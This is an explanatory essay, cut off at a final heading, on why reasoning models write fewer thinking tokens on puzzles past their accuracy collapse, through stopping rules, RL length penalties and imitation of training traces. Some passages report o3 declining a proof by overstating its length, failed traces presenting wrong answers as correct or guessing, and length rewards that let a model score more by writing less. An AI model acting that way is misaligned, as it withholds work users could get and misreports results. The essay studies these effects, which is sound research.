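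### When stopping early would pay

Stopping early isn't necessarily a fault. It makes sense when the expected gain from further thinking is smaller than its cost, and a model of proof-writing in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) helps to work out when that is. It divides thinking into blocks of equal length. The model first has to discover a workable strategy and then carry it out. Let p(k) be the probability that it discovers a strategy in block k, and ε(ℓ) the probability that it can carry the strategy out within ℓ blocks, counting the block of discovery. The probability of success within K blocks is then

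S(K) = p(1) × ε(K) + p(2) × ε(K − 1) + … + p(K) × ε(1)

If the model hasn't succeeded after K blocks, the chance that m more blocks will bring success is

G(m) = [S(K + m) − S(K)] ÷ [1 − S(K)]

Suppose a correct answer is worth V and each block carries a penalty of c. Continuing for m more blocks is worthwhile if V × G(m) exceeds their total penalty, which is at most c × m. The model should stop when continuing is not worthwhile for any m.

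The Tower of Hanoi shows why the rule has to cover more than the next block. The method is well known, so the model finds it almost immediately, but ε stays at zero until the model has had enough tokens to list every move. A model that considered only the next 1,000 tokens would calculate that it had no chance of finishing an eight-disk tower and would stop at once, even if it could have completed the list. To stop at the right time, it needs a reasonable estimate of all the remaining work.

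At 10 tokens per move, the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 5,110 for nine and 10,230 for ten. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50,000 tokens and the model has a 20% chance of getting the list right at each size. The expected gain is 10,000 tokens, so writing the list is worthwhile for eight and nine disks but not for ten. Thinking would rise up to nine disks and then drop sharply, even though the model is just as likely to succeed at ten. If the chance of success also falls with size, stopping becomes worthwhile with fewer disks.

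An efficient problem-solver would therefore think more as puzzles get harder, and then less. A model can follow this pattern without judging a puzzle impossible. It only has to treat its chance of success as too low to justify the remaining work.

A model can also misjudge how much work a problem requires. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 declined to write a logical proof, and its stated reason was that a full solution would take several hundred lines. R1 solved the same problem in 62 lines and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 74. A model that applied the rule above with an estimate several times too high would abandon problems worth attempting.

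The questions with a missing fact are a much simpler case. Once R1 has detected that a fact is missing, more thinking can't supply it, so the expected gain is close to zero and almost any penalty for using more tokens should make it stop. Instead, it continues for thousands of tokens. Whatever shortens its traces on large puzzles, R1 doesn't consistently balance the expected gain from more thinking against the tokens required.

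The rule also requires a penalty for using tokens. Without one, a model should continue as long as it has any chance of success. Apple's prompts include no such penalty, so a model that behaves as if there were one must have learned to do so in training.

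## Length pressure in reinforcement learning

Training can teach a model to use fewer tokens even when the prompt doesn't ask for brevity. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and some developers lower the reward for longer attempts. In a widely used training method, even a tiny length penalty can affect training as strongly as a large one on problems that the model never solves. This could produce traces that grow with difficulty up to the point of failure and then shrink.

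### When every attempt is wrong

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) ÷ standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more probable, including the closing marker, and a negative one makes them less probable.

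Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, including whether to write more or less.

With a penalty of one millionth of a point per token, four wrong attempts of 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens get rewards of −0.004, −0.008, −0.012 and −0.016. The mean is −0.010 and the standard deviation is about 0.00447. The shortest attempt is 0.006 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.006 ÷ 0.00447, or about +1.34. The other three get about +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

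A penalty a thousand times larger would give the same four numbers, because it would multiply both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by a thousand. All four attempts are equally wrong, so their rewards differ only because of length. In practice, programs add a very small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the size of the penalty cancels only if the rewards differ by much more than that constant.

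The same penalty has little effect when the model solves the problem some of the time. If two of the four attempts are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the difference in penalty between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens changes the advantage by only 0.012 ÷ 0.5 = 0.024. In the all-wrong group, the same difference in length changes it by 2.68, over a hundred times as much. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that, in group-relative training, slight changes in the strength of a length penalty can noticeably change what the model learns.

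The length penalty also determines which attempts training favors when every attempt is correct, which shortens the traces on easy problems, as its designers intend. When only some attempts are correct, training still favors longer attempts if they succeed more often. A model trained this way should therefore write little on easy problems, a lot on problems it can sometimes solve, and less on problems it can't solve.

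The change would be gradual. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 20% of the time gets every attempt in a group wrong only about 3% of the time. That figure rises to 44% at a 5% success rate and 85% at a 1% success rate. This would explain why thinking peaks near the accuracy collapse rather than at a fixed puzzle size, since the pressure sets in wherever each model stops succeeding.

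The explanation also requires that training include enough problems the model never solves, and that what the model learns on them carry over to puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. This transfer is plausible because the model's activations contain information about difficulty, and training could teach the model to stop early when they indicate very high difficulty. But it depends on whether the model represents a large puzzle similarly to the maths and programming problems it kept failing.

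### Which attempts lose points for length

Published designs differ mostly in how they treat wrong answers. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe the training of a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They compare the length of each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

A correct answer gets λ as its length reward, and a wrong answer gets λ or zero, whichever is lower. So a wrong answer loses points if it is in the longer half of the range, but gains nothing for being short.

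This doesn't stop training from favoring short failures when every attempt in the group fails. In the example with four wrong attempts, the length rewards are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. After training subtracts their mean of −0.17, the two shortest attempts have positive rewards, so their tokens become more probable.

Du and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller length reward would have a smaller effect. *REA-RL* (2025) combines nearly the same length reward with the full GRPO formula. Its length reward is 0.5 higher for every attempt, but subtracting the mean removes this difference. The table shows the advantages in the all-wrong group, assuming all other rewards are equal and the length reward counts in full.

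| Length of wrong attempt | Proportional penalty, divided by standard deviation | Kimi k1.5 | REA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | +1.34 | +0.17 | +0.82 |
| 8,000 tokens | +0.45 | +0.17 | +0.82 |
| 12,000 tokens | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,000 tokens | −1.34 | −0.33 | −1.63 |

All three designs favour stopping early on a problem that the model never solves. The proportional penalty always favours the shortest attempt most, whereas the other two only discourage the longer half of the model's attempts. But the range of lengths shifts as the model learns. Once attempts of 16,000 tokens become rare, the longest attempt in a group might have 12,000, and the penalty then applies to attempts that were previously short enough to avoid it.

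*ERR+* (2026) uses a similar asymmetry, explicitly to keep short wrong answers from earning a bonus. It measures how far each attempt's length is from the group's average and penalizes wrong attempts only if they are longer than average. If training then subtracts the group's mean reward, short failures get a positive advantage here too.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticizes the Kimi design for encouraging short wrong answers, because a model could then raise its score by writing less instead of solving more problems. *Kevin* (2025) reports a possible example. Its researchers were training models to write CUDA kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips, and tried the Kimi penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on R1's output. After ten training steps, the model had stopped writing any chain of thought and its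 reward had collapsed. This was a single run, and the published account doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it shows that a length penalty can quickly remove reasoning that a model needs.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize length only in correct answers:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

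The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α, which is less than 1, sets the strength of the length penalty. With α = 0.2, four correct attempts with the same lengths as in the example earn rewards from 0.96 for the shortest to 0.84 for the longest, so even a very long correct answer scores far above a wrong one. If every attempt in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and create no pressure on length.

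*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that measuring length in standard deviations still penalizes long correct answers too much. Answers between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens get the same spread of penalties as answers between 300 and 600, although the longer ones probably belong to harder problems. The paper proposes a penalty that almost vanishes at the longer lengths. The choice of penalty affects how steeply thinking rises with difficulty, but has less effect on what happens beyond the point of failure.

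*DAPO* (2025), a training system whose developers include the TikTok owner ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes length only near the token budget used in training. The length term is

- 0 for up to 16,384 tokens,
- (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096 for 16,385 to 20,480 tokens,
- −1 beyond that.

An attempt of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point, while the four attempts in the example lose nothing. The system also discards every problem on which all attempts are right or all are wrong, and samples others until the batch is full. So even the penalty near the budget can't affect problems the model never solves. This kind of training would keep traces below about 16,000 tokens on any problem, but it wouldn't make them shrink as problems get harder.

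A hard cap has an effect even without an explicit length term. If training counts every cut-off attempt as wrong, attempts that finish in time score higher on problems the model can solve. *DAPO* found this scoring noisy, since a cut-off attempt may contain sound reasoning. Leaving such attempts out of the update raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 30% to 36%. The explicit penalty near the budget, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%.

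*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) found that about a tenth of its model's outputs were abnormally long and repetitive, so it gives attempts that exceed the maximum length a reward of −1, which is worse than the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. When every attempt in a group is wrong, this penalty favours attempts that finish over those that run out of tokens. The design doesn't favour short failures over medium-length ones, because its other length term, which gets stronger as more attempts succeed, is zero for wrong answers.

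Several other designs ease the length pressure on hard problems. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) applies either no length penalty or only the one from *DAPO* to questions it classifies as hard. However, it penalizes length in wrong answers to medium-difficulty questions when at least half of the attempts are wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests ALP, a method that scales the penalty according to how often the model solves the problem. Such scaling can fail in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation restores a small but nonzero penalty on never-solved problems to full size.

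*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes furthest and encourages longer attempts on problems that the model never solves, so that it explores more. The researchers also tested versions that subtracted an average length from the length of these attempts, for example the average for correct answers to questions of similar difficulty. All of these versions led to lower accuracy, which suggests that pressure towards the average on unsolved problems prevents a model from learning to solve some that it otherwise could.

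### Training that makes failures longer

Even without a length penalty, the way an algorithm computes its updates can change the length of wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces one such effect to GRPO, which divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length in tokens. If two wrong attempts have an advantage of −1, each token in a 4,000-token attempt gets a weight of −1/4,000, while each token in a 16,000-token attempt gets only −1/16,000. Training discourages the longer attempt's tokens a quarter as strongly, which lets long failures persist. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

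They removed the division by length and by the standard deviation, and their model's wrong answers no longer kept getting longer during training. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm whose definition doesn't include it. *DAPO* replaced the average within each attempt with an average over all tokens in the group, after the original version had produced an unhealthy growth in length.

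Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reject this explanation but agree about the result. They point out that a longer attempt also has more tokens to add up, so dividing by length doesn't simply shrink its contribution. This is true of the attempt as a whole but doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' point about each token. They argue instead that when the advantage is negative, training can lower its loss (the quantity it minimizes) by making the token that ends the attempt less probable, and the model then tends to continue. But training can also lower the loss by making any other token in a failed attempt less probable, including a "wait" that kept it going, so their argument alone doesn't establish that attempts get longer.

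An experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides better evidence. It compared two versions of a simpler training method, one using only correct answers and the other using both correct and incorrect answers. Training on both led to longer outputs.

In GRPO with a pure correctness reward, however, this effect requires groups that contain both right and wrong attempts. If every attempt is wrong, the advantages are all zero and remain zero after division by length. The bias should therefore lengthen failures on problems the model sometimes solves, where several studies in the earlier sections found longer failures, but it has no direct effect on response length for problems the model never solves.

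Dividing by length has the opposite effect when every attempt in a group is wrong and the reward includes a length penalty. In the example, the attempt with 4,000 tokens has an advantage of +1.34 and the one with 16,000 has −1.34. After the division, the advantage per token is four times as large in magnitude for the short attempt as for the long one. The algorithm therefore mainly reinforces stopping early and does less to discourage the long attempt.

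PPO behaves differently on unsolved problems. It doesn't compare attempts within a group. Instead, a second network predicts the reward from the text so far, and training compares the actual reward with the prediction. The reward comes at the last token, and its influence on earlier tokens fades by a factor λ at each step back, typically 0.95. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the Kimi formula.) Fatemi and colleagues show that, if the predictions change little from token to token, the average loss for an attempt of T tokens is proportional to

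−R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

plus a bounded error, where R is the final reward minus the last prediction. With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, this comes to 10/T, or 0.0025 for 4,000 tokens and about 0.0006 for 16,000. A failure costs less per token if the model spreads it over more tokens. For a positive R, the sign flips and short answers do best.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the R1 family on four olympiad problems that it had never solved despite extensive sampling. Every attempt got a reward of −0.5. The responses grew longer during training as the loss fell. By their own formula, the loss would fall whenever responses got longer, whatever the reason, so this correlation doesn't show that minimizing the loss drives the growth, although they treat it as direct evidence. The growth itself is better evidence, since no attempt succeeded.

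When they trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolved olympiad problems, its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They explain this through the KL term, which in the original GRPO penalizes drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. When all advantages are zero, this penalty is the only term left in the training objective, and they suggest that shorter responses incur less of it.

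This would be a second way for training to produce short failures, without any length penalty. But the explanation is incomplete, because until the model changes, the KL term is zero for responses of any length and doesn't favor short ones. Something else must have started the drift. The caption of their plot also refers to the minimum response length, so it's not entirely clear how much typical responses shortened. They expect that large training sets often hide the problem, because most batches contain some problems with both right and wrong attempts. *DAPO* and Liu and colleagues drop the KL term altogether.

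*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, found that without explicit control, responses kept getting longer as training continued, regardless of difficulty. The paper calls this "length inertia". Doubling the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but improved the reward only marginally.

The following table lists the direct effect each design would have on problems that a model never solves. Training on other problems can still change the length of the traces for these problems, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

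| Training design | Pressure when every attempt is wrong | Prediction beyond the point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness reward only | none, apart from a possible KL term | no direct change |
| GRPO with a proportional penalty on all attempts | towards the shortest, at full strength | thinking decline |
| REA-RL | away from the longest, at full strength | thinking decline |
| Kimi k1.5 | away from the longest, limited in size | milder thinking decline |
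| Arora and Zanette | none | no direct change |
| DAPO | none, because it discards the group | no decline, but traces stay below the cap |
| Balancing the Reasoning Load | towards longer attempts | longer failures |
| PPO with a negative reward for wrong answers | towards longer attempts | longer failures |

Only length penalties that apply to wrong answers predict the decline. Training a model to be concise therefore doesn't by itself explain shorter traces on impossible puzzles, because some of the best-known training methods don't penalize length on such problems.

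### Trace length by difficulty, before and after training

Length training can make a model's thinking rise more steeply with difficulty. After only 100 training steps, Arora and Zanette's method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by about 50% on grade-school problems, 30% on the harder MATH problems and 16% on the 2024 AIME, so the hardest problems lost the smallest share. Accuracy stayed about the same, falling one percentage point on MATH and rising slightly on the AIME.

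Training can also shorten answers without a length term. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight maths problems that it could sometimes solve. Its responses shrank from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens on MATH-500 and from 12,104 to 6,752 on the AIME, while accuracy fell by about three points on each. The relative cut was again smaller on the harder test, the AIME (44% against 59%).

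Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, used a reward that takes account of difficulty. They first had a reference model attempt each problem several times and recorded its success rate and average length. A correct answer with thinking then earned a bonus proportional to

exp(−a × length ÷ reference length)

where a is the reference success rate, scaled by 0.9. If the reference model always succeeds, a correct answer of the reference length gets about 41% of the full bonus. If it succeeds one time in ten, the same answer gets about 91%, so length costs little on hard problems. A model could also skip thinking entirely and collect the full bonus if its answer was right. Wrong answers to the same problem all got the same reward, whatever their length.

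On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the model's average token count fell 48%, from 1,199 to 619. On the 2024 AIME it fell 28%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in three tries rose from 46% to 56%. The model used its thinking mode for about a fifth of the easiest MATH-500 problems, more than 70% of the hardest and every AIME problem. A 7-billion-parameter version wrote more on the AIME after training than before.

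Shim and colleagues also measured models that other groups had trained to be more efficient. The table compares four of those models, and their own, with their baseline, the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the R1 family. GSM-Plus consists of altered grade-school problems.

| Model | Tokens on GSM-Plus | Tokens on the 2024 AIME | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 590 | 14,195 | 24 |
| LC-R1, which removes redundant parts of traces | 546 | 7,972 | 15 |
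| ThinkPrune, which tightens a token cap in stages | 609 | 6,236 | 10 |
| LASER, which rewards answers within a target length | 562 | 8,425 | 15 |
| AdaptThink, which learns when to skip thinking | 716 | 5,806 | 8 |
| When2Think | 1,052 | 10,236 | 10 |

With these methods, thinking increased less from the easy test to the hard one, mainly because the traces on hard problems were shorter. LC-R1's accuracy on the AIME was also ten percentage points lower. All the models still wrote at least eight times as much on the hard test as on the easy one.

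These results don't rule out length pressure as a cause of the decline. The AIME was hard for the baseline but not beyond its ability, and an average over 30 problems mixes those a model sometimes solves with those it never does. Several of the methods also put no length pressure on wrong answers below a cap. A better test would train one model twice, penalizing length in all attempts the first time and only in correct ones the second, then test both versions on puzzles of increasing difficulty, including many well past the point where they fail. If length pressure on failures causes the decline, it should appear only in the first version, or be much stronger there.

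### The rewards behind R1, o3-mini and Claude

DeepSeek has published more about its training than OpenAI or Anthropic has. As the first section described, R1-Zero's reward covered only correct answers and proper use of the markers. For the released R1, DeepSeek's paper describes further training stages and rewards, including a reward for keeping the trace in a single language, but it doesn't report a length penalty.

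There is no published evidence that length pressure caused the decline in R1, but DeepSeek's account is too incomplete to rule it out. *DAPO* reports that its first GRPO run scored 30% on the AIME, against 47% for a comparable DeepSeek model, and concludes that the R1 report may have left out critical training details.

The reward for using the markers could also have put indirect pressure on long attempts. An attempt that runs out of tokens before closing its trace presumably loses this reward. In a group of wrong answers, attempts that finish would then get a positive advantage and attempts that run out would get a negative one. *Ring-Zero* reports that length rose rapidly while the reward stagnated when its format reward required only the thinking tags. This runaway growth stopped when the model got credit only for properly ended responses. But such a rule only favours finishing before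 the cap, so it doesn't explain why R1 would stop at a small fraction of its budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the composition of the training rewards for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including whether they contained a length penalty and whether any penalty applied to wrong answers. The companies also have not said how they scaled the advantages or whether the training set kept problems that the model never solved. According to the table of designs, each of these details can determine whether training produces a decline in thinking tokens.

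Length pressure is most plausible for o3-mini, which showed the clearest decline. It was a small model meant to be cheap to run, and Arora and Zanette point out that long traces can make a reasoning model unprofitable. The *Kimi k1.5* report, published the same month OpenAI released o3-mini, shows that at least one company was already penalizing long wrong answers. OpenAI must also have trained o3-mini to write more at high effort than at low. One published method, LCPO, states a target length in the prompt and rewards the model partly for how closely it meets that target. None of this is evidence of what OpenAI did.

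o3-mini's long outputs on the missing-fact questions count against a simple version of this account, in which training taught it to stop early whenever success was unlikely. OpenAI may not have included such questions in training, though, and their wording is nearly identical to that of questions the model solves easily. The learned pressure might apply only to problems that look long or difficult from the start.

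DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Apple study to imitate example responses, mostly written by R1, without any reinforcement learning. No length penalty could have acted on the model directly, but Shojaee and colleagues still found that its use of thinking tokens declined. If length pressure caused that decline, it must have come through the examples.

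## Stopping habits learned from training examples

Results from the Qwen model trained on R1's responses suggest that imitation alone might be enough to shorten traces on hard puzzles. A model that learns to predict the tokens of example traces also learns where traces end, because the closing marker is one of those tokens. This habit doesn't depend on estimating whether a problem is solvable. It should work well on problems that resemble the examples, but on others it may end a trace too early, too late or not at all.

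### Trace length on familiar and unfamiliar mazes

R1 and o3-mini learned from text that outsiders can't inspect. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) therefore studied a small model whose training data they had generated themselves. Its traces imitate A*, a standard search program for finding shortest routes. In a maze, A* repeatedly takes the cell on its list with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left, then adds the open cells around it to the list. A trace records these operations in order, so the length of the true A* trace measures exactly how much searching a maze requires.

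The model has 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its A* trace and a correct route. Wilson's algorithm generated all the mazes, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells. On new mazes of this type, the model found a correct route about 80% of the time.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, compared the lengths of the model's traces with the lengths of the true traces. On new Wilson mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model nearly always wrote more for a maze that required more searching. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, perhaps because a few very long traces distorted it. On grids with randomly scattered walls, which the model had never seen, both correlations were 0.02.

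The model also solved none of the 1,000 grids with scattered walls. Because the comparison is between mostly successful attempts and attempts that all failed, it can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of failure. The model solved 83% of mazes from another unseen generator, Kruskal's algorithm, which also leaves a single route between cells. Familiarity therefore seems to depend more on a maze's layout than on the program that produced it.

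Palod and colleagues also tested 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, which need very little searching. In their example, the goal is four moves away and the true trace has 25 operations, or about 125 tokens. The model solved only five of the 100, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. It may have kept writing because every trace in its training data ended when the search reached the goal. If the imitated search goes wrong and never reaches the goal, the model doesn't get its usual cue to stop.

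The paper concludes that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires. The second claim is too strong, because trace length very closely tracked the amount of search required on familiar mazes. The experiments also compare types of maze without measuring their distance from the training data. They do show that a model can learn to match trace length to difficulty on one type of problem but fail to do so on another.

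Valmeekam and colleagues found that training a model to write traces helped it solve mazes even when the traces' lengths were unrelated to the mazes. They trained another model on the same mazes but paired each maze with the trace of a different one. This model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correctly matched traces and 10.0% for one trained on routes alone. They report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, in the same ways.

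### Puzzles larger than any training example

The training data of the models in the Apple study probably contains few or no twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi solutions with all 4,095 moves written out. If models partly recall trace length from training examples, these models have few or no examples of how long such a trace should be. A model might imitate a short textbook explanation in one run and a long worked solution in another, and in a third it might never reach its usual cue for stopping.

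If models stop by recalling habits from training examples, trace lengths should therefore become erratic, varying more between runs and following puzzle size less closely. Some traces should run to the token budget. An average of 25 such traces could rise or fall from one size to the next. Recall alone would not explain a decline that continues over several sizes in several models, although filtering out runs without a final answer could make erratic lengths look like a decline.

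Recall is better at explaining why the decline and the accuracy collapse happen at similar sizes. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose true traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, but only 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. If the relation between problem size and trace length also breaks down just beyond the longest training examples, the decline and the collapse would coincide without either causing the other.

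To make traces steadily shorter, the training examples would have to be shorter for larger puzzles. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, because textbooks often list all the moves for three or four disks and give a formula or a recursive program for the general case. A model that had learned this pattern would list the moves for small towers and describe a general method for large ones. Shojaee and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that models' approach to complexity has more to do with "learned solution distributions" than with the actual amount of computation. But the idea doesn't work for Tents, where a large grid has no standard short description, and checking it for any puzzle would require the developers' training data.

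### Settling on a wrong answer early

A trace could also end too soon because the model has already settled on an answer. Shojaee and colleagues looked for this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. They extracted the candidate solutions from each trace, tested them in simulators and recorded how far into the trace each one appeared.

On the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then continued with wrong ones. With five to seven disks, it tried wrong solutions first, and its solutions got slightly better later in the trace. With eight or more disks, accuracy was close to zero throughout, and Claude often stayed with an early wrong solution.

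They describe this last behaviour as wasting the remaining token budget, which seems to conflict with their finding that Claude uses fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles. If the budget is the ceiling of 64,000 tokens, Claude leaves most of it unused. The two statements are consistent only if "remaining" means the rest of the trace that Claude actually writes. Suppose it writes 20,000 tokens for seven disks and 12,000 for nine, and settles on a wrong solution for nine disks after 2,000. The last 10,000 tokens are then wasted, even though the trace is shorter. The study's data can't confirm these invented numbers because it gives positions as fractions of a trace, not in tokens.

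The analysis may also miss reasoning on large towers, because a simulator needs a list of moves and can't check a passage that only describes the pattern. If Claude abbreviates more as the tower grows, the candidates become less typical of its traces. They also come from the model with the mildest decline, since OpenAI hides o3-mini's traces.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured early commitment more directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut each trace at eleven points from beginning to end, had the model answer immediately several times at each point, and recorded how often these answers matched the final one. If the answers match from the start onward, the trace probably had little influence on the final answer. They call this pattern premature confidence.

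The tests covered two models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Apple study. On a test of everyday knowledge, traces with premature confidence contained an average of 0.47 logical flaws, compared with 0.17 in traces where confidence built up gradually. On graduate-level science questions, the relative difference was much smaller (2.78 compared with 2.50).

Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. Gai and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When they told one such version to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, while a version that normally wrote long traces solved 98. The training objective they describe has no length penalty, although GRPO's division by length favours short correct answers.

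The researchers also found more premature confidence after training on harder puzzles. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. On hard problems, the model rarely reasons its way to the right answer, so training has little good reasoning to reinforce.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the Countdown experiments compared the model's early answers with the correct answer instead of its own final answer. The score is strongly negative if the model reaches the correct answer only late in the trace, and close to zero if its success rate stays the same throughout. It averaged −0.276 for the easier puzzles and −0.018 for the harder ones. But a trace that never reaches the correct answer also scores zero, and the model solved only 19% of the harder puzzles, compared with 79% of the easier ones. If failed traces contribute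 nothing, dividing by these success rates gives about −0.35 and −0.09 per successful trace. The difference between the two scores stays about the same, but their ratio falls from about fifteen to about four.

These results can't yet explain the thinking decline. Gai and colleagues compared models trained on puzzles of different difficulty, but the decline appears when a single model is tested on larger and larger puzzles. A model that commits to an answer early may also keep writing to justify it. Early commitment would shorten a trace only if it also made the closing marker more likely. It could do so, since Huang and colleagues found that the marker tends to rank highly when the model is confident in its reasoning. But when the answer is a list of a thousand moves, it is hard to say what the model could have settled on before writing the list.

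### Switching between approaches

A model can also abandon a good approach before working it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. It is different from the thinking decline, because frequent switching went with longer traces in the two models they mainly studied, R1 and an early version of QwQ. On competition maths problems, wrong responses had on average 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between approaches.

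In one example, QwQ set out an approach that could have solved the problem in its first 411 tokens. It then used about 7,270 tokens on 24 more attempts and ended with a guess. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer, according to two other models used as judges. The 70% figure is approximate because the judges were right about 82% of the time on 90 test cases.

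*SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that hasty switching becomes more common on harder maths problems and in wrong answers. But not every switch is a mistake. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which results and assumptions a Qwen3-8B trace had established at each step, and checked whether an abandoned line of reasoning could still have succeeded. A simple search for words like "alternatively" flagged some steps as underthinking, but half of those steps left a line that had already failed.

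When the model abandoned a workable assumption, it typically spent about a fifth of the trace on other approaches before returning to it, if it returned at all. It was about as likely to end with a wrong answer as in other traces of the same length. Switching therefore helps explain why failed attempts are often long. It can't explain why average traces get shorter on the largest puzzles, unless the model switches for a while and then gives up sooner as the puzzle grows.

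### How failed traces end

Training could teach a model several ways to finish without solving the problem. If the reward counts only correct answers, a wrong guess scores the same as an admission of failure, and a guess might be right, so training favors guessing. The model may learn to hand over a program from textbooks and websites that solve the Tower of Hanoi this way. It may learn to declare a list too long to write from examples in which people or other models shorten lists. None of these habits requires the model to work out whether it could solve the particular puzzle.

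Some studies have counted how often failed traces end with the model openly giving up. This was common in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on the Tower of Hanoi and in DeepSeek V3.2's on topological puzzles. On other tasks, most failed traces end differently.

*Knowing When to Quit* sorts failures on Countdown puzzles into three types, none of which is quitting early. In 57% to 68% of failures, depending on difficulty, the model presents a wrong solution as correct, for example one that uses a number twice. In another 30% to 40%, it keeps proposing new combinations, in one example until it reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens. In the rest, it gets stuck repeating itself, and the share of these failures drops from 13% to 2% as the puzzles get harder.

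Loops are another sign that imitation doesn't reliably teach a model when to stop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes OpenThinker-3, a small model trained on the traces of QwQ-32B, repeating one statement endlessly on a competition problem. When QwQ continued from the text just before the loop, it made progress and didn't loop. In this test, both models always picked the most probable token, which makes loops more likely than ordinary sampling does.

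How failed traces end also depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B failed on logic grids, it typically ran out of tokens, while on an arithmetic game and planning problems it typically gave a wrong answer. They report that "premature finalization" raises the odds of a wrong ending about tenfold, by far the largest effect of any failure type they define. This is less informative than it sounds because a trace counts as finalizing prematurely if its answer contradicts the task or the results it has established, which is close to the definition of a wrong answer. The label also doesn't mean that the trace is short.

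*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) classifies 2,847 failed traces by the kind of error, not by how they end. The most common error is losing track of where elements are. Of the 2,880 failures sampled, only 12 were excluded because a timeout or the 8,192-token limit cut them off, so the models in this study nearly always stopped by themselves.

Counting provides the clearest evidence of guessing. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length (the median was 50 items) and then failed abruptly. Some wrong answers were off by a fixed amount, such as exactly 100, which suggests that the model had kept most of the count. Others clustered at round numbers regardless of the true count, as guesses would. Such a guess requires no judgement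 about the sequence, but it can follow a short trace or a very long one.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) provides only weak evidence that failed traces end early. On problems that ask whether a logical formula can be true, wrong traces were about half as long as right ones and began their final answer sooner, 77% of the way through instead of 90%. But all the wrong traces came from Llama3-8B and all the right ones from Qwen3-14B. The difference in length didn't hold up in comparisons within one model family, so the most likely explanation is that Llama writes less.

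### Telling a habit from a judgement

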